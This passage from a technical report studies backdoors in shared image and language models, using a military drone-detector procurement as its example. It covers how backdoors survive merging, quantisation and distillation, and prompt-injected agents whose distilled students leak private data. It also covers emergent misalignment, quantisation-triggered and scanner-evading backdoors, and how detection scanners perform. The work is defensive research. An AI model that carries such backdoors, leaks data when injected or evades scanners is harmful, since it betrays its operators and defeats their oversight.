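The numbers α₁ and α₂ set how much each model contributes. If someone poisoned only the first model, after it branched from the base, merging multiplies that model's weight changes, including those behind the backdoor, by α₁. At α₁ = 0.3, those changes shrink to 30% of their original size, and the backdoor may stop working. But if the backdoor was already in Θ₀, it remains in the first term at full strength, and merging weakens it only if the fine-tuned models had begun to unlearn it.

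Experiments on the first case have had mixed results. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) found that merging a backdoored language model with others greatly reduced the attack's success, even when some of the others were not entirely clean. *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) also found that ordinary backdoors tend to fail after merging, but it presented one for image models that kept working across a range of merging weights. Merging is therefore a poor safeguard against an attacker who expects it. The ministry would have even less reason to expect protection if it merged its detector with an ally's and both came from the same poisoned image model.

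Compression usually changes a model less than fine-tuning does. The most common form, quantisation, rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. If these values are a distance s apart, no weight within their range moves by more than s/2. Good quantisation keeps the rounding errors small enough to preserve clean accuracy, and a robust backdoor usually survives them too.

An attacker can also exploit the rounding. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong and colleagues trained image models that behaved normally at full precision but showed a backdoor once quantised. Quantisation changed each weight only slightly, but the models had been trained so that those small changes added up to the backdoor. The ministry therefore can't rely on tests of the contractor's full-precision model, and needs to test the file that runs on the drone.

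Pruning, another form of compression, deletes weights or whole neurons that seem unimportant. A neuron that responds only to the trigger looks idle on clean data, so pruning the least active neurons might remove it. Pruning the smallest weights might miss it, because an idle neuron can have large weights. In Riaño and colleagues' simulated arm, deleting the least active 10% of one group of neurons before fine-tuning made almost no difference. The arm followed the attacker on 38.7% of triggered steps, compared with 39.2% after fine-tuning alone.

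### Training one model on another's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. A backdoored teacher gives the attacker's answer when an input contains the trigger, so the student learns that answer if the training inputs include the trigger. If none of them does, the teacher's answers will all look normal and the student is not directly trained on the hidden behaviour.

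The example detector's label-suggesting tool is a teacher in this sense. If it has inherited a backdoor and some of the drone footage shows vehicles with the trigger, any wrong labels the analysts don't correct become poisoned training data, even for a detector built on a different base model.

Boisvert and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a backdoor it doesn't have. They hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a clean teacher agent was using, and the agent sometimes followed them and sent private data to an outside server. They then trained smaller student models on recordings of the teacher's work. Only 5% of the tool-use recordings and 2.3% of the web recordings were poisoned. When the students later encountered the same hidden instructions, they leaked data in 100% of tool-use tasks and 92% of web tasks. The instructions alone had worked 17% and 41% of the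 time, respectively, so the training had made the students much more likely to follow them.

Subliminal learning, the effect that passed on a fondness for owls through Cloud and colleagues' number sequences, can also transmit harmful traits. In another experiment, the researchers used a teacher model that had become hostile after training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, but students trained on the remaining sequences still gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions.

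The mathematics explains why the student needs the same starting weights. Suppose both models begin at Θ₀, and the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount Δ_T. On a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by approximately JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that describes how the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by

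Δ_S ≈ c JᵀJ Δ_T

where c is a small positive number. It follows that

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ c ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input shows. With a different starting model, the same weight may have a different function and the student's J no longer matches the teacher's, so the argument gives no reason to expect the hidden trait to carry over. The argument also covers only small steps, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass in a full training run.

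Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network. They trained a teacher to read handwritten digits, and gave both teacher and student three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then identify more than half of the digits in a standard test, where guessing would get about 10%. A student with different starting weights did not gain this ability.

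That experiment makes the base model shared by the labelling tool and the example detector more of a concern, but the effect is less likely in the contractor's situation. The student in the experiment copied exact numerical outputs, whereas the tool supplies only boxes and class names, which analysts then correct. The detector has also been fine-tuned on overhead images before it is trained on those labels, so it no longer starts from the same weights as the tool did. Using a labelling tool with an unrelated base model would remove most of the remaining risk from subliminal learning, but it would not prevent wrong labels on triggered vehicles.

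### Survival in the example detector

The example detector's two rounds of fine-tuning probably affect a backdoor differently. The overhead-image dataset is large and looks very different from everyday photographs, so the contractor has good reason to retrain every layer on it. A crude backdoor from the public image model may well fade in that round, or turn into a general loss of accuracy when the trigger is present. The military dataset is small, which favours a low learning rate and frozen layers. A backdoor that survived the first round or entered through the overhead images would therefore have a good chance of surviving the second.

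A backdoor would be much harder to dismiss if the publisher had planned for overhead vehicle detection from the start. The investigator can ask the contractor for the training log, which should show which layers the contractor froze, the learning rates and the number of steps in each round. The log is enough to judge which rows of the table apply, but ruling out a backdoor requires tests on the finished detector.

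| Condition | Effect on a backdoor's survival | In the example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen early layers | Raises it, though new last layers may not give the attacker's chosen answer | Likely in the military round |
| High learning rate with all layers training | Lowers it, often at some cost in accuracy | Plausible in the overhead round; the log will show |
| New task very unlike the old one | Usually lowers it, but Jin and colleagues' attack survived such a change | Everyday photographs to overhead views |
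| Attacker can guess the final task and classes | Raises it | "Vehicle" is easy to guess; the ministry's exact classes are harder |
| Trigger absent from the clean data | Raises it, because training does not correct the response | Likely for an unusual painted patch |
| Trigger common in the clean data, with correct labels | Lowers it, especially for a narrow trigger | Possible if the trigger resembles ordinary markings |
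| Backdoor in the network's design | Fine-tuning has no effect | An engineer must read any code supplied with the model |
| Contractor starts from a complete pretrained detector | Probably raises it, because more of the original layers remain | Not the case, since the base is an image model |
| Merging with another model | Lowers it if only one model is poisoned; little help if the common base is | An ally's detector may have the same base |
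| Quantisation | Usually little effect, but can activate a backdoor designed for it | The ministry must test the file on the drone |
| Labels from a compromised model | Can restore a backdoor that fine-tuning had removed | The labelling tool has the same base, so analysts should recheck its labels |

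## Estimating how many systems are affected and in what ways

Lineage graphs show which systems could have inherited a backdoor from the public image model. To estimate how many did, an analyst also needs to know the chance that the backdoor survives each round of training.

### From a lineage to an expected number

For each downstream system v, the analyst multiplies the survival probabilities along the path that leads to it:

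q(v) = s₁ × s₂ × …

If π is the chance that the shared component is compromised in the first place, the expected number of affected systems is

E[N] = π × Σ q(v)

An affected system here means one that carries a working backdoor, even if it never meets the trigger.

Suppose allied forces field 40 vehicle detectors, all built from one base model. Five contractors each adapted the base into an intermediate model, and each intermediate model was the basis for eight detectors. A backdoor in the base survives the first step with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. Each detector then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of inheriting it, so a compromised base would affect 40 × 0.4 = 16 detectors on average. If the chance that the base is compromised is 2%, the expected number of affected detectors is 0.02 × 16 = 0.32.

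Some systems have more than one path to the same component. The example detector could inherit a fault through its weights or through the labels its labelling tool suggested. If the first path has a 0.4 chance of passing on the backdoor, the second has a 0.1 chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46.

All these probabilities are invented, and real estimates would be rough. In experiments, fine-tuning has left a compromise anywhere from fully intact to completely removed. If the second step's probability were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a compromised base would affect fewer than two detectors on average, and at 0.95 it would affect about 30. The 2% is even harder to estimate, because there is no confirmed military case from which to calculate a frequency. An analyst should therefore give a range and state which assumption matters most.

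### What the average hides

If 40 detectors had nothing in common and each had its own 0.8% chance of containing a backdoor, the expected number with a backdoor would also be 40 × 0.008 = 0.32, but the risks would be very different.

| | One shared base | 40 unrelated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number affected | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 2.0% | 27% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | 1.8% | Less than one in a trillion |
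| Expected number of others affected, once one is found | 16.3 | 0.3 |

To get the third row for the shared base, the analyst considers how many of the five intermediate models, k, carry the backdoor. Each of the 8k detectors built on those models then has an even chance of inheriting it:

P(N ≥ 10) = 0.02 × Σ C(5, k) 0.8ᵏ 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ × P(at least 10 of 8k inherit) ≈ 0.02 × 0.92 ≈ 1.8%

The average of 0.32 affected detectors combines a 98% chance that none are affected with a 2% chance that about 16 are, so it describes neither situation. The unrelated detectors are much more likely to include an affected one, but the chance that more than two are affected is only about 0.4%.

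Each bad detector can do more harm when many others are also bad, so the two cases are not equal. A ministry can usually cover for one or two bad detectors with other drones or human observers, but may have no cover for 16. Sharing a base also makes pairs of detectors less reliable as checks on each other. Two unrelated detectors would both contain a backdoor in about one in 15,600 cases, while two that share the base but have different intermediate models would both contain one in about one in 310 (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4).

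The calculation may still understate the clustering because it treats the adaptations as independent, although contractors often follow the same published training recipe. In the extreme case where a backdoor survives either every adaptation or none, the average remains 0.32 affected detectors, but there is a 0.8% chance that all 40 are affected.

### How concentrated shared components are

No armed force has published a record of which of its models were built from which others. The best public evidence comes from Hugging Face, and it suggests that many models are commonly built from the same base model.

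*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models connected with about 3,900 applications on the site. It found that 90.1% descended from 161 base models, and that 26 of these bases had more than 1,000 descendants each. The sample started from models that applications already used, so it may overstate the concentration across the whole site.

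Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models. One example, an IBM language model, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Some families on the site run to nearly 40 generations, but most of the chains in the application study had no more than two steps. Short chains give a backdoor fewer chances to fade. If it survives each step with probability 0.8, it has a 64% chance of lasting two steps and about a 0.01% chance of lasting 40.

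Few suspect models have recorded fine-tuned descendants. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, often for an unsafe file format rather than a backdoor. Only 136 had any recorded fine-tuned children, with 419 children in total. Four models accounted for about half of these. YOLO11 had the most, with 100, and belongs to a detector family that Ukrainian drone developers have adapted. The average across all flagged models is about one child per 40 models, which is almost no guide to the danger from a compromised YOLO model.

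Counting a model's fine-tuned versions also misses people who use the model without fine-tuning it. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tuned versions, but Nguyen and colleagues found its name in the code of 449 software projects and 82 public applications.

Downloads are also concentrated among the companies and volunteers who convert popular models into smaller or faster versions, since people often download the converted file instead of the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads to three such groups. A compromise at one of them could affect users of many unrelated base models, so two detectors built on different base models might still be exposed to the same compromise. A model's lineage should therefore list whoever converted the file as well as whoever trained it.

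These counts rely on what developers choose to record. Laufer and colleagues could include only declared links, and found that documentation gets shorter down the family tree, with a parent model's description about twice as long as its child's. Records are poorer for datasets, and the application study found recorded links to other datasets for only 68 of 2,406. Longpre and colleagues report that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A ministry can count the known descendants of a bad base model and treat the result as a minimum, but public records would hardly help it begin such a count for a bad dataset.

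### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from separate lineages can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In one collection of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

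Shared origins explained part of this. In the larger collection, sharing a basic design raised agreement by about eight percentage points, and coming from the same company by about seven. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who uses the two best models on the market to check each other may therefore get less independence than one who uses two mediocre models.

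One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. An investigator who finds two detectors whose errors match that closely should check whether the lineage records omit a connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of that is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore overstate how similar the models are internally, but an analyst who consults all three still gets much less than three independent opinions. The same applies to an armed force that replaces one commercial model with two or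 three.

These are ordinary language model errors that nobody planted. Investigators therefore can't conclude from a shared error alone that two models share a backdoor. Two detectors may both miss a camouflaged lorry simply because camouflage is hard to detect. A ministry estimating the chance of joint failure should also add the risk of ordinary shared errors to the result of its backdoor calculation.

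### Why the effects are hard to predict

The reach calculation counts affected systems but does not show how each would behave. Even the attacker may not know, partly because later training by others can weaken a backdoor, alter it or occasionally strengthen it.

*Homeopathic Learning* shows how clean data can do the last of these. The researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using 500 images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then read new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, raised the figure to 60.5%.

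This is probably because every image of a digit from 0 to 4 in the first dataset had the patch, so the network could learn the labels without separating the effect of the patch from that of the digit. Adding clean images made it rely on the patch. An attacker who poisons a public dataset cannot choose what clean data each contractor will add, so the same poisoned images could have almost no effect on one detector and create a strong backdoor in another.

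An ordinary object may resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor by accident. Suppose that 16 affected detectors each examine 10,000 vehicles a month, and one vehicle in 100,000 carries a similar marking. The backdoor would activate by accident about 1.6 times a month across all the detectors, possibly in one run by a friendly army or a border agency, and someone might investigate each time.

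Some evidence, mostly from language models, suggests that backdoors can affect a model's behaviour even when the full trigger is absent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger combined Harry Potter with an obsessive tone. Each part alone, in calm talk about Harry Potter or obsessive talk about other fiction, produced unusual activity inside the model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, all containing a trigger, but the resulting misbehaviour was only weakly tied to that trigger. An attacker can make a backdoor more specific to its trigger by adding training examples that pair similar inputs with normal answers, but this requires more control over the data.

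The attacker cannot test most of the systems that inherit the backdoor. A military contractor has no reason to publish its fine-tuned model, and a crop-survey company may not bother to publish its own. After the component is released, the attacker may not even learn which systems use it.

**Broader changes in behaviour.** Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people when asked about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

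Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested, both with more than 200 billion weights. The affected models usually learned the coding task before their other behaviour deteriorated, so stopping training earlier often avoided the problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found some deterioration in all four large model families it tested, which fits the idea that larger models are more susceptible.

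*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair had a similar effect to training on insecure code, and that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts.

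The exact percentages are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also measured rates of 4.5% to 5.9% in a model trained on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art. A low rate may therefore reflect the scoring method or the disturbance that any unusual training causes.

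The same poisoned data may affect different versions of a base model differently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. An attacker who tests poisoned data on one version of a base model could therefore get the opposite result on the next.

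A backdoor can also produce behaviour that its training examples never showed. Betley and colleagues used the term "inductive backdoor" for cases where the model learns the hidden behaviour by generalising instead of memorising. They had also found that training GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names from an 1838 book made it answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. *Homeopathic Learning* turned this into a backdoor by putting the name "Michael" before each request for an outdated bird name. The training data contained 600 such examples and 20,000 with other names and modern bird names. All the bird names were genuine, and none of the examples mentioned the 19th century. After this training, one open-weight model answered Michael in the 19th-century manner 71.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% after training on the 600 examples alone.

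*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced inductive backdoors in the same model and found that the internal features shared by other kinds of backdoor did not capture them. An investigator who knows how one backdoor works may therefore have little idea what another will do.

Unintended behaviour may also appear only in certain settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained several large models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models looked normal in standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding examples, even though nobody had designed this as a trigger. If hidden traits pass between models through generated data, they may also change, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up both its teacher's trait and related ones.

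Most of this applies to the language models in systems such as Maven, since a vehicle detector has no opinions or manner of speaking. The nearest equivalent in a detector is a loss of accuracy on things the attacker was not targeting. For example, Gu and colleagues' backdoors for stop signs also made their detector worse at reading speed limits. The investigator should look for that sort of side effect in the example detector. An analyst's assistant built on a poisoned language model has many more possible effects, and nobody could list them all in advance.

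### NotPetya as a precedent

An attack through ordinary software has already spread far beyond its target. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It wiped computers across Ukraine and also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack the same day. The US government later put the damage at about $10 billion, and in 2021 Lohn still ranked NotPetya as the most costly cyber attack to date.

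The attack resembles a poisoned base model because the hackers targeted a shared supplier. By altering one product, they reached every organisation that installed it, including ones they had probably never heard of.

Unlike a backdoor in a model, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine within a network, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and did most of its damage in hours. A model's backdoor reaches a new system only when somebody downloads the weights and builds on them, which may take months. NotPetya also did much the same thing to every computer it infected, whereas a crop-survey company could use an affected model for years without the model seeing a marked tank that would trigger the backdoor. The number of systems that inherit a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to the number it harms.

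NotPetya's victims knew that something had happened, so Lohn's examples of Heartbleed and Juniper Networks are better comparisons for a flaw that spreads widely and stays hidden. Heartbleed, an accidental error in a common encryption library, had exposed users for years when researchers announced it in 2014. At that time, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were open to data theft. At Juniper Networks, intruders changed the code of a security product, and customers around the world installed the altered product for several years before the company noticed the change.

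### Does unpredictability deter attackers?

An attacker who cannot predict which systems a backdoor will reach, or what it will do there, may decide the attack is not worth the effort. A commander planning a strike needs to know that an enemy's detector will fail at a certain place and time. Poisoning a base model does not guarantee this, and the attacker cannot test the backdoor on the real target without risking discovery. The backdoor could also end up in systems used by the attacker's own forces or an ally's, since rival armed forces draw on the same public models. An accidental activation in a civilian product could expose the operation before the war it was meant for.

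Lohn suggests that countries might refrain from corrupting some shared resources. Many countries have an interest in declaring datasets and models for self-driving cars off limits, because corrupting them would mainly endanger civilians. This is a proposal for an international understanding, not evidence that any government has held back.

The argument is strongest for an attacker who needs one particular system to fail. In the invented case, a compromised base has only a 40% chance of affecting any chosen detector. But an attacker who wants to weaken the whole fleet has about a 92% chance of affecting at least ten of the 40 detectors. The uncertainty about individual systems largely averages out across a large family if the adaptations differ enough for their outcomes to be independent.

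A well-chosen trigger also limits harm to bystanders. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update, but the Russian intruders then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US agencies. They accepted infecting so many systems because they could choose where to act. A trigger that only the attacker's own vehicles carry would give similar but weaker control, since the attacker could not check which systems would respond.

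Hershkovitz argues that attackers can often cause downstream effects cheaply, while defenders must spend heavily to detect, verify and repair them. An attack that costs little can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. Hershkovitz adds that a dormant backdoor leaves defenders unsure whether any of their models are clean, and that this doubt could be useful to an enemy even if the backdoor never works. NotPetya is evidence that at least one state has released a weapon it could not fully control.

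Unpredictability probably makes careful governments less likely to poison a widely used base model, particularly one that their own forces use. It is less likely to stop an attacker who wants general disruption or does not mind who else is hurt. A ministry that accepts this argument should lower only π, the chance that the base model is compromised, in the reach calculation. Cutting π from 2% to 1% would still leave a 0.9% chance that ten or more of the 40 detectors are affected together.

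## Testing and cleaning a model before it is accepted

A detector's weights can contain a backdoor even if its lineage is well documented and its software is clean. The ministry therefore has to test the model itself before accepting the example detector, and decide what to do if a test raises suspicion.

### What an ordinary test set can prove

Suppose the ministry shows the detector n pictures of tanks, and it never mistakes one for a civilian lorry. If the true rate of that error is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

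(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 pictures without an error, the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%.

That bound applies only to pictures like those in the test, which are unlikely to include the trigger. If an enemy paints the trigger on every tank, the detector receives a different kind of picture, and its error rate could be anything up to 100%. Testing on more pictures like the original ones would not rule this out.

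A tester has almost no chance of guessing a trigger that must be matched exactly. A patch of 10 × 10 black or white squares can have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. But many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

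Attackers can make a backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together in different parts of a prompt. A tester looking for odd words would miss the length trigger that Wen and colleagues used. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that a language model can pass standard safety evaluations and still misbehave when its instructions mention a particular year.

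### How TrojAI tested scanners

A scanner is a program that examines a model and scores how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Much of the public evidence on scanners comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, described in its final report by Reese and colleagues. From 2020, its evaluators trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models in successive rounds. Research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

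The programme's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The teams mostly relied on reconstructing the trigger and analysing the weights, but they also studied what happens inside a model as it runs.

### Reconstructing a trigger

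Training changes a model's weights to suit a fixed set of pictures. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, keeps the weights fixed and changes the pictures. The scanner looks for a small patch that makes the model give one particular wrong answer on many different pictures. In a widely used version, it minimises

Σᵢ L( F((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), t ) + λ|m|

Here the xᵢ are clean pictures, t is the wrong answer being tested, and p is the patch's pattern. The mask m sets which pixels the patch covers, and |m| is the patch's size. A larger λ penalizes large patches more heavily.

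The scanner works as follows:

1. It takes a few clean pictures of one class, such as tanks, and picks a wrong answer, such as "lorry".
2. It starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how each pixel affects the loss, and nudges the pixels towards the wrong answer.
3. It repeats this until the patch works or progress stops, then moves on to other pairs of classes.
4. It compares the results. If one wrong answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, or one patch works on nearly every picture, the model is suspicious.

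This gives the investigator a patch to print and test, which a suspicion score alone does not. But the search is slow, particularly for object detectors, because the patch could go on any object and affect any of many predicted boxes. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector, while the contest allowed 10 minutes.

ODSCAN, built by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the most likely pairs of classes, then concentrates on the boxes whose predictions are already shifting towards the wrong answer. It also searches only for polygonal patches, since most backdoors in object detectors use patches. On 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

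Many false alarms occur because a clean model has learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that a patch can exploit. TrojAI's researchers call these weaknesses natural trojans. In clean object detectors, some patches succeed more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in its wrong answer to tell the two apart.

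Ex-Ray, a TrojAI tool, is designed to distinguish planted backdoors from natural weaknesses. It compares the features a patch changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch makes the model classify a tank as a lorry by imitating a lorry's ordinary features, it is probably exploiting a natural weakness. An enemy could still use the patch, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

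### Examining the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model on any pictures. The scanner summarises each layer with figures such as the average, spread and extremes of its weights. It also uses singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier is then trained on these figures from models known to be clean or backdoored, and learns which combinations suggest tampering.

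Comparing networks by their weights is difficult because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two equivalent networks can have their weights in different places. Sorting the weights first helps. In one test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

A simpler check uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. A backdoor that sends any triggered picture to one class may give that class's row an unusually large total. The investigator needs no other models to test whether the total is an outlier, but ordinary variation between networks makes the result less certain.

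The two main methods did very differently from one TrojAI round to the next. These are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for each method in three rounds of vision models:

| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

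The first object-detection round used only two network designs and one dataset, which made it easier to learn what a normal model looked like. The later round had more variety. A linear version of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the first round but between 0.51 and 0.56 in the later one, which is close to guessing.

Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the scanner, but building the collection of known models takes a lot of computing time. TrojAI's simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 200 reference models would take 1,000 to 2,000 processor-hours, and the ministry would have to guess which backdoors to put in half of them. The method also gets weaker as models grow, because an attacker can spread small changes over more weights.

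Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector and four guardrail models on their backdoored AI agents, and all five failed to catch the agents. Guardrail models are separate models that screen an agent's inputs and actions.

### Examining activity inside the model

The activations are the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes one input. A linear probe uses them to tell whether a backdoor is active. The investigator records the activations h at one layer for inputs with and without the trigger, and subtracts the two averages:

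d = average h (backdoor active) − average h (backdoor inactive)

For a new input, the probe calculates the sum d · h. A high value means that the input resembles the triggered ones.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on the first 40 language models from one collection. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal usually appeared within the first few layers. The probes did worse when the attacker's chosen text could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately after it, averaging 0.865 compared with 0.998. But the researchers trained each probe using a trigger they already knew, so these figures don't measure how well probes can find an unknown backdoor.

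Some probes can be trained without examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements. Researchers had deliberately backdoored the models in those experiments, and a real attacker's model might represent its hidden behaviour differently.

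*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used unusual internal activity to search for an unknown trigger. In a model whose trigger was based on the word "deployment", the top-ranked group of prompts included "you are now deployed". None of the prompts in that group set off the backdoor, so an investigator who relied only on the model's answers would have missed this clue.

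Another approach, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into a large set of features that people may be able to interpret. A TrojAI study used one to compare a clean model with a backdoored one and could not isolate a feature for the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had better results with models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Suppressing a suspicious feature may therefore leave the backdoor working.

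Most of this work concerns language models. For image classifiers, TrojAI researchers found that backdoored networks tend to have unusually direct links between the activity of early and late layers. Checking for these links could help test the example detector, but the researchers developed the method on classifiers, not detectors.

### Scanners and unfamiliar backdoors

The best recent results for language models come from scanners that exploit how firmly a model memorises its poisoned examples. BAIT, from the Purdue team, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each possible first word and checks whether the model then predicts one particular continuation with unusual certainty, whatever the prompt. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, against 0.61 for adapted older methods, and achieved a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model scanning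 contest.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner makes a model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples, then looks for strings that recur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since by the same calculation as for the tank pictures, the true rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner was less reliable on six models that wrote insecure code, whose malicious output varied. It was tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

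TrojAI's evaluators also tested image scanners on rounds they had not been built for. Scanners that did well in their own round often did badly in others, although some teams' later entries worked on a wider range. Adapting scanners from images to text took substantial new work. Scanners were very sensitive to details that a buyer may not know, such as the suspect model's learning rate and length of training.

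Weak backdoors can also be harder to detect. Four teams had perfect scores in the language-model contest, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the same scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the median fall in AUC for weak backdoors was less than 0.05, so the effect varies. Weak backdoors matter for the example detector because fine-tuning may have weakened a backdoor without removing it.

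An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat a particular scanner. TrojAI researchers built one that bypassed trigger reconstruction by changing how the model responds to patterns close to the trigger. A scanner may therefore perform worse than its published score once attackers know how it works.

### From the laboratory to the field

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called SABER to test AI on battlefield systems. DARPA says researchers have mostly tried attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial patches in simulations or well-controlled settings, so the risks to operational systems "remain largely unknown". SABER aims to build a model red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and give it the tools and skills to do this repeatedly.

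ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes the targets of SABER's assessments as autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles close to being fielded. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that nobody has a well-developed capability for such assessments. He is particularly interested in how an adversary might combine several kinds of attack.

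To test the example detector, a red team could print a suspicious patch, put it on a vehicle and fly the drone past it at different heights and in different weather. A patch that works on a still picture may fail in those conditions. A real object or a combination of markings may also activate a backdoor that the scanner's digital patches missed.

### What a positive or negative scan means

Suppose that 1% of models are backdoored, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore

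90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

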